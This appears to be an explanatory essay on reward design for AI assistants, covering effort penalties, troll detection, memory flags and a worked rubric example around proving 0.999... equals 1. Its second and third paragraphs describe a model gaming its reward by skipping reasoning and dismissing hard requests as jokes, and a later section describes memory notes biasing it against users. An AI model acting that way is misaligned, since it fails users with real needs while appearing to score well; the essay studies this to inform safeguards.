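Training a model to use fewer tokens can eventually reduce its accuracy. In *AdaptR1* (2026), a model learned to answer questions that require several linked facts. Its accuracy score rose above 0.6 while its reasoning shrank from about 120 tokens to 80. Further training cut the reasoning to about 60 tokens, and the score fell to about 0.45.

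The same pressure could make an assistant neglect short messages. Suppose training gives one point for a correct reply and deducts 0.1 for reasoning. Reasoning makes no difference to 95% of short messages, but on the other 5%, skipping it cuts the success rate from 90% to 20%. Skipping it loses 0.035 points per message on average (0.05 × 0.7) but avoids the 0.1 deduction. A model that can't tell the two kinds of message apart scores highest by never reasoning about short messages, and then fails on 80% of those that need it.

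So far this model has misjudged only the difficulty of requests. If the developer also rewards it for giving trolls short replies, it can save the same effort by treating a hard or unclear request as a joke. A sensible safeguard would be to reward saved effort only when the grader has confirmed that the lower-effort reply met the user's need.

### Trolls who adapt and memories that last

Trolls can learn which clues an assistant uses to judge sincerity. If all the trolls in the invented data started pasting in code, the model that relies on attachments would miss every one of them and flag only the 36 sincere users who attached nothing. Developers would have to keep collecting new examples from both groups and stop using any clue that trolls had learned to fake.

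Sincerity is harder to fake over a whole conversation than in an opening message, because a troll has to respond to the assistant's answers and may get bored. If the troll keeps it up, the result is a reasonable conversation, which does the developer little harm.

Memory creates the opposite problem, because old evidence can keep counting against someone. Demir and colleagues note that irrelevant cues can come from a model's persistent memory as well as from the prompt. If the assistant in the earlier example of a million messages saves a flag as the note "user is hostile", the person starts every later chat with a 27% probability of bad faith instead of 2%. If one more blunt message is flagged, the probability rises to 87%, even if both flags came from the way the person always writes.

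A note that a user was rude could also lead the assistant to give thin answers, which could make the user rude again and seem to confirm the note. An assistant could avoid this by remembering facts that help it answer, such as which shop software the person uses, rather than its opinions of them. If it must record abuse, the record could expire. Developers could also apply consistency training to memory, using pairs of identical requests in which only one user has a note about a bad day last month, but this too is untested.

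### One message, four replies

A rubric could combine several of these ideas. In this proposed example, an assistant has just mentioned that 0.999... equals 1, and the user types "lol prove it". The author may be a doubtful student or a baiter. The model writes four candidate replies:

- **Short proof:** the proof that subtracts x from 10x, in four lines, with an offer to explain why the subtraction is allowed
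- **Essay:** the same proof and explanation inside 600 words on the history of infinity
- **Wrong answer:** "It rounds up to 1."
- **Question:** "Would you like an informal argument or a formal proof?"

The grader weights each requirement differently for the two authors. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, already varies its weights by type of task. The weights here are invented.

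| Requirement | Weight for the student | Weight for the baiter |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct proof | 5 | 0 |
| States nothing false | 2 | 5 |
| Explains the doubtful step, or offers to | 2 | 0 |
| Is short and calm | 1 | 5 |

Each reply gets the full weight for every requirement it meets. The last column assumes that a quarter of the people who send this message are baiters.

| Reply | Score for the student | Score for the baiter | Average |
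|---|---|---|---|
| Short proof | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Essay | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Question | 3 | 10 | 4.75 |

A common form of reinforcement learning compares each score with the average for the group, which is about 6.2. Training would therefore make the short proof much more likely, the essay somewhat more likely, and the other two less likely. As short proofs became more common, the group average would rise above 8, and training would start to discourage the essay as well.

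The short proof is the best reply whatever the share of baiters, so the assistant doesn't need to know who is asking. Without the short proof, the essay would be best until baiters made up about 55% of senders, and the question would be best after that.

For the baiter, the essay and the wrong answer both score 5, although only the essay is true. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) identifies this as a general weakness of adding up points, since replies with different faults can get the same reward. The paper's alternative estimates a reply's overall quality from the pattern of requirements it meets, and it scored 1.7 points higher than the standard method on medical, scientific and other tasks. A simpler remedy here would be to give zero to any reply that contains a false statement.

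Some messages could come from either a sincere or an insincere user, and no single reply suits both. When a user politely asks for a twentieth source on the Moon landings, a sincere person may need another search, but the assistant should tell a sealion clearly that it has already answered. The developer has to guess how likely each kind of user is and how much harm a mistake would do, and once the assistant is trained on that guess, any error affects every conversation of this kind.
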